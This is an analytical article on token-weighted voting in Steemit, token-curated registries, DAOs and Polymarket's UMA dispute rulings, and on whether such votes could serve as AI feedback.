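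Extra effort doesn't justify the extra weight either. Under the cost assumption that Tsoukalas and Falk use to solve the model, a voter with nine times the tokens of an equally able colleague gets a signal only three times as precise. So in the ten-voter example, the person with half the tokens should get a quarter of the weight rather than half.

Everyone also makes too little effort, because each person bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the ten voters know very little in advance and all make some effort. With equal holdings, the model's formulas put the error variance 78% above the level a central planner would choose. When one person holds half, the figure is 88%. Concentration increases the large holder's effort, but it reduces the effort of the other nine by more.

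Unequal holdings help in this model when the better-informed voters hold more tokens. The best distribution gives each person tokens in proportion to the cube of their initial precision, so if one of two voters starts out twice as precise as the other, that voter should hold eight ninths of the tokens. But platforms do not normally choose who owns their tokens. In simulations with 20 voters and random holdings, slightly uneven distributions were more accurate than an equal one about half the time, and very uneven distributions about 20% of the time. Tsoukalas and Falk suggest that trading might move tokens toward the best-informed people if the subject of the votes stays the same. General AI feedback covers subjects from medicine to poetry, so no single distribution of tokens could suit all of it.

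### Voters who want something other than accuracy

Most importantly, the model leaves out disagreement about the goal. Its voters know different things, but they all want the estimate to be right because only accuracy affects the value of their tokens. A voter who wants a particular answer would behave differently, and token holders might want one when they rule on a disputed fact they have also bet on. To raise the ten-voter estimate by one point, the holder of half the tokens has to raise their vote by two points, while a small holder would have to raise theirs by eighteen.

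*Blockholder Voting* (2017), an earlier summary of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, reports that some shareholders will try to counter a large holder they know to be biased. They then vote to offset the bias instead of reporting what they know, so the pooled judgment loses information even if they succeed.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, study voters who differ in both information and preferences. In their example, some members of a department always want to hire a candidate, others always want to reject, and the rest want to hire only if the candidate is good, which nobody knows for certain. The goal is the decision a majority would favor if they knew the truth. A simple vote can fail to reach it even when everyone wants the same thing, such as when most people share a mistaken prior belief and only a minority has the relevant knowledge. In Schoenebeck and Tao's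 method, voters report what they have learned, what they prefer, and how they expect others to answer. They prove that honesty is a stable strategy under this method, which requires voters to know how many people of each kind there are.

Their model gives each person one vote. If votes were instead weighted by tokens, and members who always want to accept held 51% of them, the department would hire everyone and the interviews would be pointless. Even if those members were excellent judges of candidates, that would justify giving extra weight only to their judgment of a candidate's quality. A single vote combines that judgment with their preference for accepting, so weighting the vote by stake increases the influence of both.

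Voters who can trade their tokens may also be tempted to vote against their own information. In Meirowitz and Pi's *Voting and Trading* (2020), shareholders vote on a policy and can then buy or sell shares. An individual vote changes the policy only if the result is close. Otherwise it mainly influences what traders believe, so a shareholder with good news can profit by voting as if the news were bad, then buying after the price falls. As the number of shareholders grows, the chance of a correct decision settles below that of a single person with one signal. Steem's thirteen-week withdrawal schedule would obstruct a voter who wanted to raise the price and then sell, but it would not stop one who wanted to lower the price and then buy.

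### Whether people with more at stake judge better

The largest body of evidence comes from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as a forecast. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, treat the price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each commits. They analyzed trading on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, in the month before the 2024 election.

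| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of dollar volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The traders who supplied most of the money earned the best returns, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it looks because so much depended on one event. In the main presidential contracts, the heaviest traders put 64% of their money on Donald Trump, while the one-trade group put 73% on Kamala Harris. If Harris had won, the one-trade group would have looked more skilled.

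Crane and Strumpf's findings on bias do not depend on who won. Among people who made one trade, those from Republican areas put 6.8 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions than those from Democratic areas. Among people with more than 100 trades, the dollar-weighted gap was indistinguishable from zero. The gap was also close to zero among traders with over $10,000 of volume, so the result is not just an effect of counting trades. Weighting by money removed a political bias that counting each trader equally would have kept.

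A cap on stakes also went with less accurate forecasts in the 2024 national race. Accuracy here is measured by the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast probability, so lower is better. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, while the markets without a cap scored 0.166 to 0.185. Forecasting models based on polls scored 0.241 to 0.252. These scores again come from one election, in which the markets had given Trump better chances than the models did. In 24 House races where little money changed hands, a polling model was more accurate than the prediction market Kalshi.

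Results from Polymarket, a larger, blockchain-based market, separate skill from money more clearly. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth, according to The Jerusalem Post. But large profits did not reliably identify those traders. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. Pew Research Center found that among Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, 33% lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained a similar amount. So heavy trading does not guarantee good judgment, even if the most accurate traders trade heavily.

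Large traders may also be less independent than their number suggests. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that large investors on Polymarket allocate their money more similarly to one another than small investors do, and that small investors' choices are more politically biased. The large investors' agreement is reassuring if each found good information separately, but if they follow one another, the market price counts the same few opinions many times.

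On balance, this evidence suggests that people who bet more on a particular forecast tend to be less biased, and are probably more accurate. The finding is hard to apply to token votes because traders decide how much to risk on each question. They can bet heavily where they know something and stay out elsewhere, and when they are wrong they lose money, which reduces their influence over later prices. A token holder normally brings the same stake to every question and keeps it after a bad vote, unless the system includes a penalty. Bittensor, an AI network that weights ratings by stake, allows a more direct check on whether stake follows performance.

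It is also unclear how much of the markets' accuracy comes from money. Research reviewed in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found play-money markets roughly as accurate as real-money ones on sports, but less accurate on other kinds of events. Successful traders gain influence in both kinds of market, but in play-money markets that influence comes mainly from earlier correct forecasts rather than outside wealth. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared markets with polls that ask people for probabilities, and found the two equally good at identifying the best forecasters. A company that tests its raters on questions with known answers can therefore estimate their accuracy and weight them by it without asking anyone to put up money.

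## Token-weighted votes on posts, lists and proposals

Blockchains keep a public record of who voted, for what and with how much stake, so researchers can examine token-weighted voting in more detail than most elections allow. Steemit, where members have rated posts since 2016, is the closest precedent for AI feedback because members judge pieces of content. Token-curated registries use the same kind of weighted voting for lists, and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) use it for proposals about money and software.

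### Steemit and the market for votes

Members of Steemit lock STEEM tokens on the platform to gain voting stake. An upvote then adds support to a post:

support added ≈ stake × remaining voting power × chosen strength / 50

Voting power starts at 100%. A full-strength vote uses about 2% of it, and 20 percentage points return each day, so a member can sustain about ten such votes a day. Members can also delegate stake, which lends its voting weight to another account while they keep the tokens.

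Support builds up for seven days and then determines the post's share of a common reward pool. In August 2018 the pool paid out about 53,800 STEEM a day, or roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate that Li and Palanisamy use in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019). The author takes 75% of a post's reward and the voters divide the other 25%. An individual voter receives:

reward = 25% of the post's reward × (√(b + v) − √b) / √T × min(t / 30, 1)

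Here v is the support that the vote adds, b is the support the post already had, T is the post's total support after seven days, and t is the number of minutes between publication and the vote. Suppose a post earns $100 and ends with 100 units of support. A member who adds the first 25 units, half an hour after publication, receives $12.50, while a member who adds the last 25 receives $3.35. Members therefore earn most by finding posts that others, especially large holders, will support later. The final factor reduces the reward for votes in the first half hour.

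The timing of votes suggests that many members were responding to this formula rather than to the posts. Li and Palanisamy analyzed 539 million operations by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. New support peaked six seconds after publication, too soon for anyone to have read the post, and again after 1,803 seconds, just as the penalty for early voting ended. Members with the least stake paid little attention to timing, while those with more stake contributed more to both peaks. Steem's white paper had argued that larger holders would take more care, and they did, but at least some of that care went into timing their rewards.

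Many authors also bought votes. Li and Palanisamy searched for payments whose message contained only a link to the sender's own post, and whose recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. About 2.9 million payments matched, or 16.17% of all transfers. One recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million. The recipients appeared to be bots, many with words such as "boost" or "upvote" in their names, and most of the 30 highest earners rented stake from large holders. The biggest lender made more than $1.5 million.

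The 16% is a share of payments, not of votes. Members cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so bought votes were a small minority by number. They probably made up a larger share of voting weight, because a vote is worth buying only if it is backed by a lot of stake. The search also misses payments in other currencies.

Renting votes undermines the main argument for weighting them by stake. The lender keeps the tokens and bears any fall in their price, but the author who buys the vote decides which post it supports. A reward model trained on such votes would partly learn which posts authors had paid to promote. Monteoliva Mosteiro (2018), in *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, also counts self-voting and voting rings, whose members vote for one another's posts, among Steemit's main problems.

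Stake weighting can distort a ranking even when nobody cheats. Kiayias and colleagues proved that if any two members hold different stakes, then on some list the best-liked post, counting everyone equally, does not come first. Suppose one member has a stake of 3 and another a stake of 1. The richer member rates the first post 1 and the second 1/3, while the poorer one rates them 0 and 1. The second post is better liked, by 1.33 to 1, but the first wins the stake-weighted vote by 3 to 2. The proof does not establish how common such lists are. Equal stakes guarantee the right order for lists of up to 70 posts. On longer lists, members run short of voting power within the seven days, so some votes count for less.

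Kiayias and colleagues also simulated rings that voted for only one post. No member liked the post, and it started at the bottom of a list of 100. Beyond a certain ring size, a few extra members were enough to spoil the order at the top of the list. Every account in these simulations had the same stake. But Steemit's formula adds up stake, so one member with thirty times the usual stake could do as much as a ring of thirty.

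Downvotes take support away from a post and use the same limited voting power as upvotes, but earn nothing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, studied downvotes cast from April 2016 to March 2020 and found no large-scale abuse. Only 3.55% of downvoters cast more than 100 downvotes. About 9% of downvotes were between pairs of users who had downvoted each other, which might indicate retaliation. Downvoted posts covered much the same topics as posts in general.

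These results are less reassuring than they look because the study counts downvotes without weighting them by stake. A large holder's downvote that wipes out a post's reward counts the same as a newcomer's that barely affects it. The topics, such as "money" and "cryptocurrency", are also too broad for the comparison to reveal a campaign against one side of an argument.

### The takeover of Steem

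Members also used stake-weighted votes to elect the committee of 21 that ran the platform. Each member could support up to 30 candidates, with their full stake behind every vote. A bloc with slightly more stake than its opponents could therefore take every seat instead of just over half. In a snapshot from the end of August 2018, Li and Palanisamy found that the most powerful voter had about $19.8 million of stake behind each vote, all of it from another user who had named that voter as a proxy. The second most powerful voter was a cryptocurrency exchange.

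*Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) measured each voter's power by removing that voter's votes, recounting the election and seeing how many committee members changed. It used daily snapshots of Steem and two similar blockchains, EOSIO and TRON. From August 2018 to February 2020, the most influential voter could change up to 20% of the seats.

In March 2020, TRON took control of Steem within an hour and forced out the sitting committee. For months afterward, removing a single voter would have changed almost the whole committee. The share of all coins locked for voting had jumped from about 50% to 65%, which suggests the takeover used about 15% of the supply. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, cite reports that major exchanges voted on Steem with their customers' tokens.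 If so, the exchanges voted with a large stake while bearing little of the risk of owning it.

Steem's design lasted longer than the original committee. Hive Blog, another social network, runs on a fork of Steem, a copy of the blockchain that split off and developed separately. Sun and colleagues note that it is similar in many ways to the original.

### Token-curated registries

*Token Curated Registries* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes how an entry gets onto a registry, using the adChain Registry as an example. An applicant deposits tokens. Anyone who thinks the entry doesn't belong can stake tokens to challenge it, and the token holders then vote. If nobody challenges the entry in time, it joins the list without a vote.

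In *Token-Curated Registries 1.0*, a set of design rules, voters commit to a hidden choice and reveal it later, so nobody can follow a running tally. Only revealed tokens count, and in the simplest setting an entry needs more than half of them. The loser of the challenge forfeits the deposit. The winner receives a fixed percentage of it, and voters on the winning side divide the rest in proportion to their tokens.

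Suppose the deposit is 100 tokens, with half going to the winner of the challenge and half to the voters on the winning side. A voter with 1% of the tokens on that side receives half a token, which may not be worth the time it takes to investigate the entry. *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) notes that some holders may therefore leave the work to others. It proposes paying holders new tokens each time they vote, equal to a fixed percentage of their holdings. This would encourage turnout, but a holder could collect the payment without looking at the entry.

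Voters on the winning side also receive the same payment whether that side is right or wrong. If everybody expects the others to admit a fraudulent website, a voter who knows better earns nothing by voting against it. Earlier game theory cited in the same paper found that good and bad results can both be stable for this reason. Secret voting doesn't solve the problem, because voters can still guess what the majority will do.

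There is little evidence about which result occurs in practice. The advertising technology company MetaX built the adChain Registry to list websites where advertisers could safely buy space. MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* reports the company's statement that adChain was the first such registry on the public Ethereum blockchain. *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* (2019) also names Civil, a registry for news, but describes the discussion up to then as mostly blog posts and the academic work as mainly game theory. Neither blog posts nor game theory can show how often the voters were right. Somebody could have compared adChain's list with measured traffic, because whether a website has a genuine human audience is a question of fact.

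Kleros settles disputes through votes by jurors who stake tokens. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) cites six Kleros cases, including one about an entry on a curated list, but six selected cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

### How often large holders decide in DAOs

Most DAOs vote on Snapshot, a website that reads voters' token balances from the blockchain. Whoever makes a proposal writes its question and options.

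In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) report in *Slaying the Dragon* that Cong and colleagues studied 342 DAOs and found that voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. Turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations.

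*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how low turnout increases a large holder's power. Suppose holders vote with only half of all tokens, and large holders with 12.6% of the total vote no. The other voters, with 37.4%, favor yes by two to one. No wins by 25.1% to 24.9% of all tokens, so the large holders defeat a proposal that most other voters support.

Insiders can also decide votes. Kitzler and colleagues identified people who had owned, administered or developed DAO projects. These contributors cast more than half of the vote on average in 66 of 872 DAOs, but only 4.26% in the median DAO. A DAO's own contributors decided about 2,100 of 35,124 proposals, or 6%. These figures are minimums because the researchers could not identify every contributor.

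Tradable tokens also let people buy influence shortly before a vote. To look for signs of this, Kitzler and colleagues checked how many tokens each voter on 8,116 proposals had held on each of the 100 days before the vote. They then recalculated the result for each day, assuming that everyone voted the same way. For 1,202 proposals (14.81%), the winning option changed at least once. These changes became more frequent as the vote approached, which is what last-minute buying would produce. But holders may also have traded for unrelated reasons or moved tokens between their own accounts, and the researchers say the pattern needs further study.

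Individual cases are clearer. Pahari and colleagues describe a user who bought a large number of tokens in the lending platform Aave just for two votes, on proposals that would have harmed the platform's stability. In 2024, a large holder known as Humpy built up a stake in Compound, another lending platform, and used it to pass a proposal to move part of the reserves into a vault that Humpy controlled.

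### How staking and delegation concentrate power

Some DAOs guard against sudden purchases by making voters lock their tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which involved buying tokens on the open market and immediately voting with them. None of the DAOs that require locking has suffered this kind of attack. With locking, an attacker would have to keep the tokens while the damage reduced their price.

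In some DAOs, locking tokens for longer gives the holder more voting power and a larger share of the profits. To get the full share, holders must give up the right to sell for up to four years. Many avoid this by handing their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and issues replacement tokens that can be sold at any time. The holders receive the profits, minus a fee, and the intermediary gets the votes. In four DAOs, this has given one intermediary about half of the voting power or more.

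| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

This resembles the rental market on Steemit. Both systems attach votes to tokens that their owners cannot quickly sell, and the owners found a way to earn money from the tokens while somebody else used the votes. Locking still makes a sudden attack harder, but it does not ensure that the person voting bears the consequences.

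Delegation has a better rationale, because small holders who lack the time to study every proposal can give their votes to someone who follows the DAO closely, and can take them back at any time. Pahari and colleagues find that delegated votes are usually more concentrated than direct ones, although delegation could in theory spread power more widely by passing on the votes of large holders who never use them. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was more than five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The gap was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. Delegation made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it.

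One cause is that most systems let an account delegate all its votes to only one other account. The 0x Protocol, which lets holders divide their votes among several delegates, was the only DAO where delegation reduced concentration. A single exception is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rules for delegating matter as much as whether delegation is allowed.

Registration rules shrink the pool of voters further. Thirty-six of the 48 DAOs require holders to register before they vote, and on average only 21% of the eligible tokens are registered. Many of the unregistered tokens sit with exchanges and lending services, which usually don't vote. When the exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. Critics objected to an exchange voting with its customers' tokens, although the customers can't vote with those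 tokens either.

### The advantage of writing the ballot

Influence in a DAO comes from more than tokens. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analyzed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot between October 2020 and November 2023. They estimated how an option's share of the vote varied with its place on the ballot, whether it meant approving the proposal, and whether the proposal's author had voted for it.

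An option that the proposal's author voted for received a share 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. The advantage was 27.1 points for options that approved the proposal and 7.7 points for the first option listed. The same option often has all three traits, since authors tend to vote for their own proposals and "yes" is usually listed first.

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. Among proposals where both the author and other people voted, the advantage fell from 45.6 to 29.7 points when the researchers removed those tokens, so other voters supplied about two thirds of it. Snapshot normally shows voters who wrote the proposal, how everyone has voted and which option is ahead. Some voters may trust the author to know more, and others may follow whoever is winning. Authors may also hold a vote only after informal discussion has shown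 that their proposal will pass. The study found only associations, so it does not establish which explanation is right.

The headline figure also includes proposals with fewer than two votes, where the author may have been the only voter. These proposals account for nearly a quarter of the options in the main analysis. Without them, the author's advantage falls to 39.7 points. In the largest financial DAOs, it is 27 to 33 points.

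AI developers can avoid some of these problems by randomizing the order of the two model responses being compared and hiding other raters' choices. If they instead let token holders vote publicly on responses that an interested party selected and ordered, the data would reflect that party's influence as well as the holders' stakes.

### Whether large holders know more or simply agree

Concentrated voting power would do less harm if large holders wanted the same results as everyone else. Balietti and colleagues report a 95% correlation between an option's voting power and the number of votes it received. This correlation is the best evidence that large holders generally vote with the majority, and it suggests that counting every account equally would usually have given a similar result.

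However, the correlation partly reflects how one-sided the votes were. When only one account votes, or everybody chooses the same option, the two measures agree automatically. Small holders may also have voted with large ones because they could see which side was ahead. And one person can run several accounts, so the number of accounts can exceed the number of people.

Removing a large holder's votes and recounting, as Li and colleagues did for committee elections, shows whether the holder was decisive, but not whether the holder's choice was good. It can also miss groups that are decisive only together. Suppose three holders with 30% of the vote each support a proposal, and everyone else opposes it. Removing any one of them leaves 60% against 10%, so none appears decisive, but removing all three would reverse the result. The recount also assumes that nobody else would have voted differently,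 which is doubtful where most holders don't vote because they expect to lose.

To account for groups, Fábrega and colleagues treat voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc. They estimate these interests partly from voting histories, then measure how evenly power is divided among the blocs. This detects concentration that token balances would miss. But people can vote alike because they share an opinion, follow an influential member or have been bribed, and a voting history alone cannot distinguish these cases. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO members said they voted with influential people to protect their own reputations, so at least some of the agreement is not independent.

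There is better evidence that some insiders know more than other voters. *Slaying the Dragon*, by Balietti and colleagues, reports that Cong and colleagues found that the people managing proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. The profits suggest that the managers had useful knowledge but used it for themselves. Such knowledge doesn't ensure that a person's vote will serve the other holders.

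*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* comes closest to testing whether large holders' interests conflict with those of other users. In its model, a large holder can gain privately from a proposal that damages the platform. A holder with few tokens would need to make an expensive purchase of many more to win the vote. A holder with a very large stake could win easily but would bear much of the damage. The danger is therefore greatest when a holder has an intermediate stake, needing few extra tokens to win and bearing only a moderate part of the loss.

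Data from 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024 fit this account. The study measures concentration as the sum of voters' squared shares, which is the inverse of the effective number of raters. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, the value of deposits on the platform grew 3.9 percentage points less per week. Growth was slowest where a large holder had an intermediate share. The link between concentration and slower growth also held when the researchers predicted concentration from airdrops, which are free tokens given away by a project. This makes it less likely that slow growth caused the concentration.

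Deposits in DAOs that rewarded voters for locking tokens grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week than in other DAOs. This supports the idea that large holders behave better when they cannot sell quickly, although Pahari and colleagues show that locking can hand votes to intermediaries. But the estimate is too large to accept as a lasting effect. At 5.6% a week, a platform that would otherwise not grow would be seventeen times as large after a year, so short bursts of growth or other differences between the DAOs probably account for part of it. Deposits are also an indirect measure of good decisions, because they can rise with the price of cryptocurrency or because a platform offers generous rewards.

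## Token-weighted rulings on disputed facts

Decisions about a DAO's money or software seldom have a correct answer, so researchers can judge them only indirectly. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on questions that usually do have a correct answer, such as whether two countries will sign an agreement by the end of a month. If traders later disagree about what happened, holders of a separate token called UMA vote on the answer. These votes have left a more detailed record than any other stake-weighted votes on questions of fact.

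### From a proposed answer to a vote

A share in the winning outcome pays $1 and a share in the losing one pays nothing, so somebody has to declare which outcome won. Polymarket's guide *Resolution* explains that a proposer names the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and the question goes to UMA token holders only if somebody challenges that one too. The holders debate for a day or two on Discord, then vote for about 48 hours. The winner of the dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's.

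Voters can choose yes, no, "too early" or "unknown". A ruling of "unknown" pays both sides 50 cents a share. Voters commit to a hidden choice and reveal it later. Each staked token carries one vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system, a ruling needs at least 5 million votes and the agreement of 65% of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question carries over to another vote. Holders who together have a little over 35% of the stake can therefore block a ruling but not impose one.

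Voters who choose the losing answer or miss a vote lose 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the voters on the winning side. UMA presents this as a penalty for voting incorrectly, but it defines the correct answer as the one the majority chose.

### Voting with the expected majority

Suppose a voter with a stake of s tokens must choose between yes and no, and thinks yes has a probability q of winning the vote. The expected penalties are:

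voting yes: 0.001 × s × (1 − q)

voting no: 0.001 × s × q

Voting yes loses fewer tokens on average whenever q is above one half. Neither line includes the probability that yes is true. A voter with 10,000 tokens might be 90% sure that the answer is no but think yes has a 70% chance of winning. That voter would lose 3 tokens on average by voting yes and 7 by voting no. A yes vote would also have the better chance of earning a share of the losers' tokens.

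Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, liken token-weighted rulings to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the contestant they expect the other judges to pick. They add that the system often works because the truth is an obvious point for voters to converge on. When the facts are plain, each voter expects the others to report them. The incentive to match other voters does harm when the facts are unclear, or when voters have a better clue to how the others will vote.

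A single penalty would take only about $5 from a holder of 10,000 tokens, at the price of 51 cents per token that Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for the financial magazine Barron's. But Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, and a holder who lost or missed all of them would have forfeited about 30% of their stake. Few people can research more than eleven questions a day, so following the discussion saves effort as well as tokens.

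Hiding the votes does not prevent this, because voters can announce their choices. One market, with about $12 million of contracts, was on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. According to Devor, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote declared support for yes on Discord, and the odds of yes rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then announced that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to no. They may have switched honestly, since under the rules voters should consider the company's clarifications. But such an announcement also gives voters a strong clue to how everyone else will vote, so Polymarket can sway a ruling without voting.

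Some voters admit that they vote as they expect others to. In DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore*, several people say the penalties push holders to do this, and the outlet saw a message from one holder who had voted against their own belief. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur maintains that the rules encourage people to vote for what they believe. In 26 of 30 recent disputes, at least 95% of the vote went to the winning answer, which fits either account because easy questions and copying both produce near-unanimity. A model trained on these votes would learn, at least in part, which answers the holders expected to win.

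### The Ukraine minerals ruling

In March 2025, UMA holders ruled on a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, which had about $7 million in trading. No qualifying agreement existed and there was still time for one, so the right ruling was "too early". Somebody proposed yes anyway, others challenged it, and the token holders ruled for yes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prediction markets settle bets, uses this ruling as its main example of a failure.

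ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reports that one large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes. That was far from enough to win alone. That share implies a total of about 20 million tokens, 65% of which is 13 million, so holders of at least 8 million other tokens must also have voted yes.

The campaign around the vote may explain why they did. A source told DL News that somebody deliberately proposed yes on a weekend, when fewer people were watching. People then allegedly filled UMA's evidence thread with messages urging a yes vote. Holders who saw those messages had reason to expect yes to win, whatever they thought of the evidence. Some may also have found the case for yes convincing. A trader known as 50-Pence admitted making the proposal and defended it by saying that the US Treasury Secretary had announced a deal on television, though the deal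 later collapsed.

According to a pseudonymous investigator, the wallet that made the proposal had bet $200,000 on yes. It remains unclear whether the proposer and the large voter were the same person.

### Who votes, and what they have bet

Rahman and colleagues found that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to decide any question if they voted together. In May 2026, Bloomberg published a similar analysis, Nicole and Pogkas's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*. It found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. CryptoRank reports that the sample included more than 6,400 addresses and that the nine were on the winning side of nearly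 every dispute they voted in.

The word "control" is too strong, because half the votes can block a ruling but cannot reach the 65% needed to pass one. The nine wallets' winning record is also hard to interpret, since they may decide the results, judge the facts well, or just be good at predicting one another's votes.

The same month, the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome, according to Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026). For Barron's, Devor randomly sampled 50 votes from a four-month period and found that 36 (72%) included somebody who had bet on the question. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, so the two analyses probably differ in how they linked accounts or in which disputes they covered.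 Both count a dispute as conflicted even if only one small voter had a bet, so neither figure measures the share of voting power held by people who had bet on the result.

In all 36 cases, the conflicted voters voted the way they bet. Honest voters would often do the same, since somebody who believes the answer is yes has reason both to bet on yes and to vote for it. A stronger test would compare the conflicted voters with voters on the same questions who had no bets. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any result. That may be true of the votes themselves, but a voter with a bet can also influence others during the debate.

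The penalty for voting with the losing side is probably too small to deter dishonesty by voters with large bets, though Polymarket argues that it works whatever a voter has bet. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed 19.7 million staked tokens in one snapshot. At 51 cents each, a voter with 10% of them has about $1 million staked and would lose about $1,000 for voting with the losing side. A bet of $200,000, like the one in the minerals case, is far larger, and a voter who helps a false answer win pays no penalty.

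One voter, known as Scout, admitted regularly voting on markets they had bet on, and the group UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of manipulation. Chepkova quotes Scout's defense that the only alternative to conflicted traders is "morons with no conflict of interest". People who bet heavily on a question probably do forecast it more accurately than those who bet little, but anyone who has bet also has a reason to want a particular ruling. UMA weights votes by tokens, regardless of what the voter knows about the subject.

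### How often the rulings are right

Very few markets need a ruling. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote over twelve months. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposed outcomes up to September 2026, also about 0.2%. A trader who stands to lose thousands of dollars to a false proposal has good reason to challenge it, so an unchallenged proposal in a large market is probably right. The lack of a challenge is weaker evidence in small markets, where few people would risk $750 to recover $50.

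But the disputed markets attract a lot of money. Outlook Money reports that 230 of them went through the process in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in total trading, an average of over $4 million each.

Many disputes are routine. Of 3,323 rulings that Liu and colleagues collected from before June 2026, 53.93% were "too early", meaning voters decided that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed it. Such cases are usually easy to decide, and a vote can settle them without any work by the company. Another 24.77% of the rulings were yes, 19.26% were no and 2.05% were unknown. But these figures record what the voters decided, so a mistake like the minerals ruling counts as an ordinary yes.

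Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) compared the outcomes of 259 disputed markets with the answers of five language models in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They told each model to search the web only for information from before the ruling, asked it three times and took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched 232 outcomes, or 89.58%. Those of Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched nearly as many, while those of two versions of GPT-4o matched 78% and 71%.

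This agreement makes it unlikely that the outcomes were arbitrary or that large holders routinely ignored the public evidence. It does not measure how often the rulings were correct, because Wen and colleagues treat UMA's ruling as the right answer. If the rulings and DeepSeek were equally accurate and made independent mistakes on yes/no questions, 89.58% agreement would mean that each was right about 94.5% of the time. But the model and the voters read much of the same news, and if it misled both, they would agree on a wrong answer. In the 27 cases where they disagreed, at least one was wrong if the question had one correct answer. Independent experts could learn a good deal by judging those cases and a sample of the others.

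The sample may also include markets that never went to a token vote, because Wen and colleagues required only one dispute, and Polymarket sends a question to UMA holders after two. Their average could hide differences between subjects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, in which language models correctly answered 99.7% of Polymarket's sports questions but only 84.3% of its politics questions.

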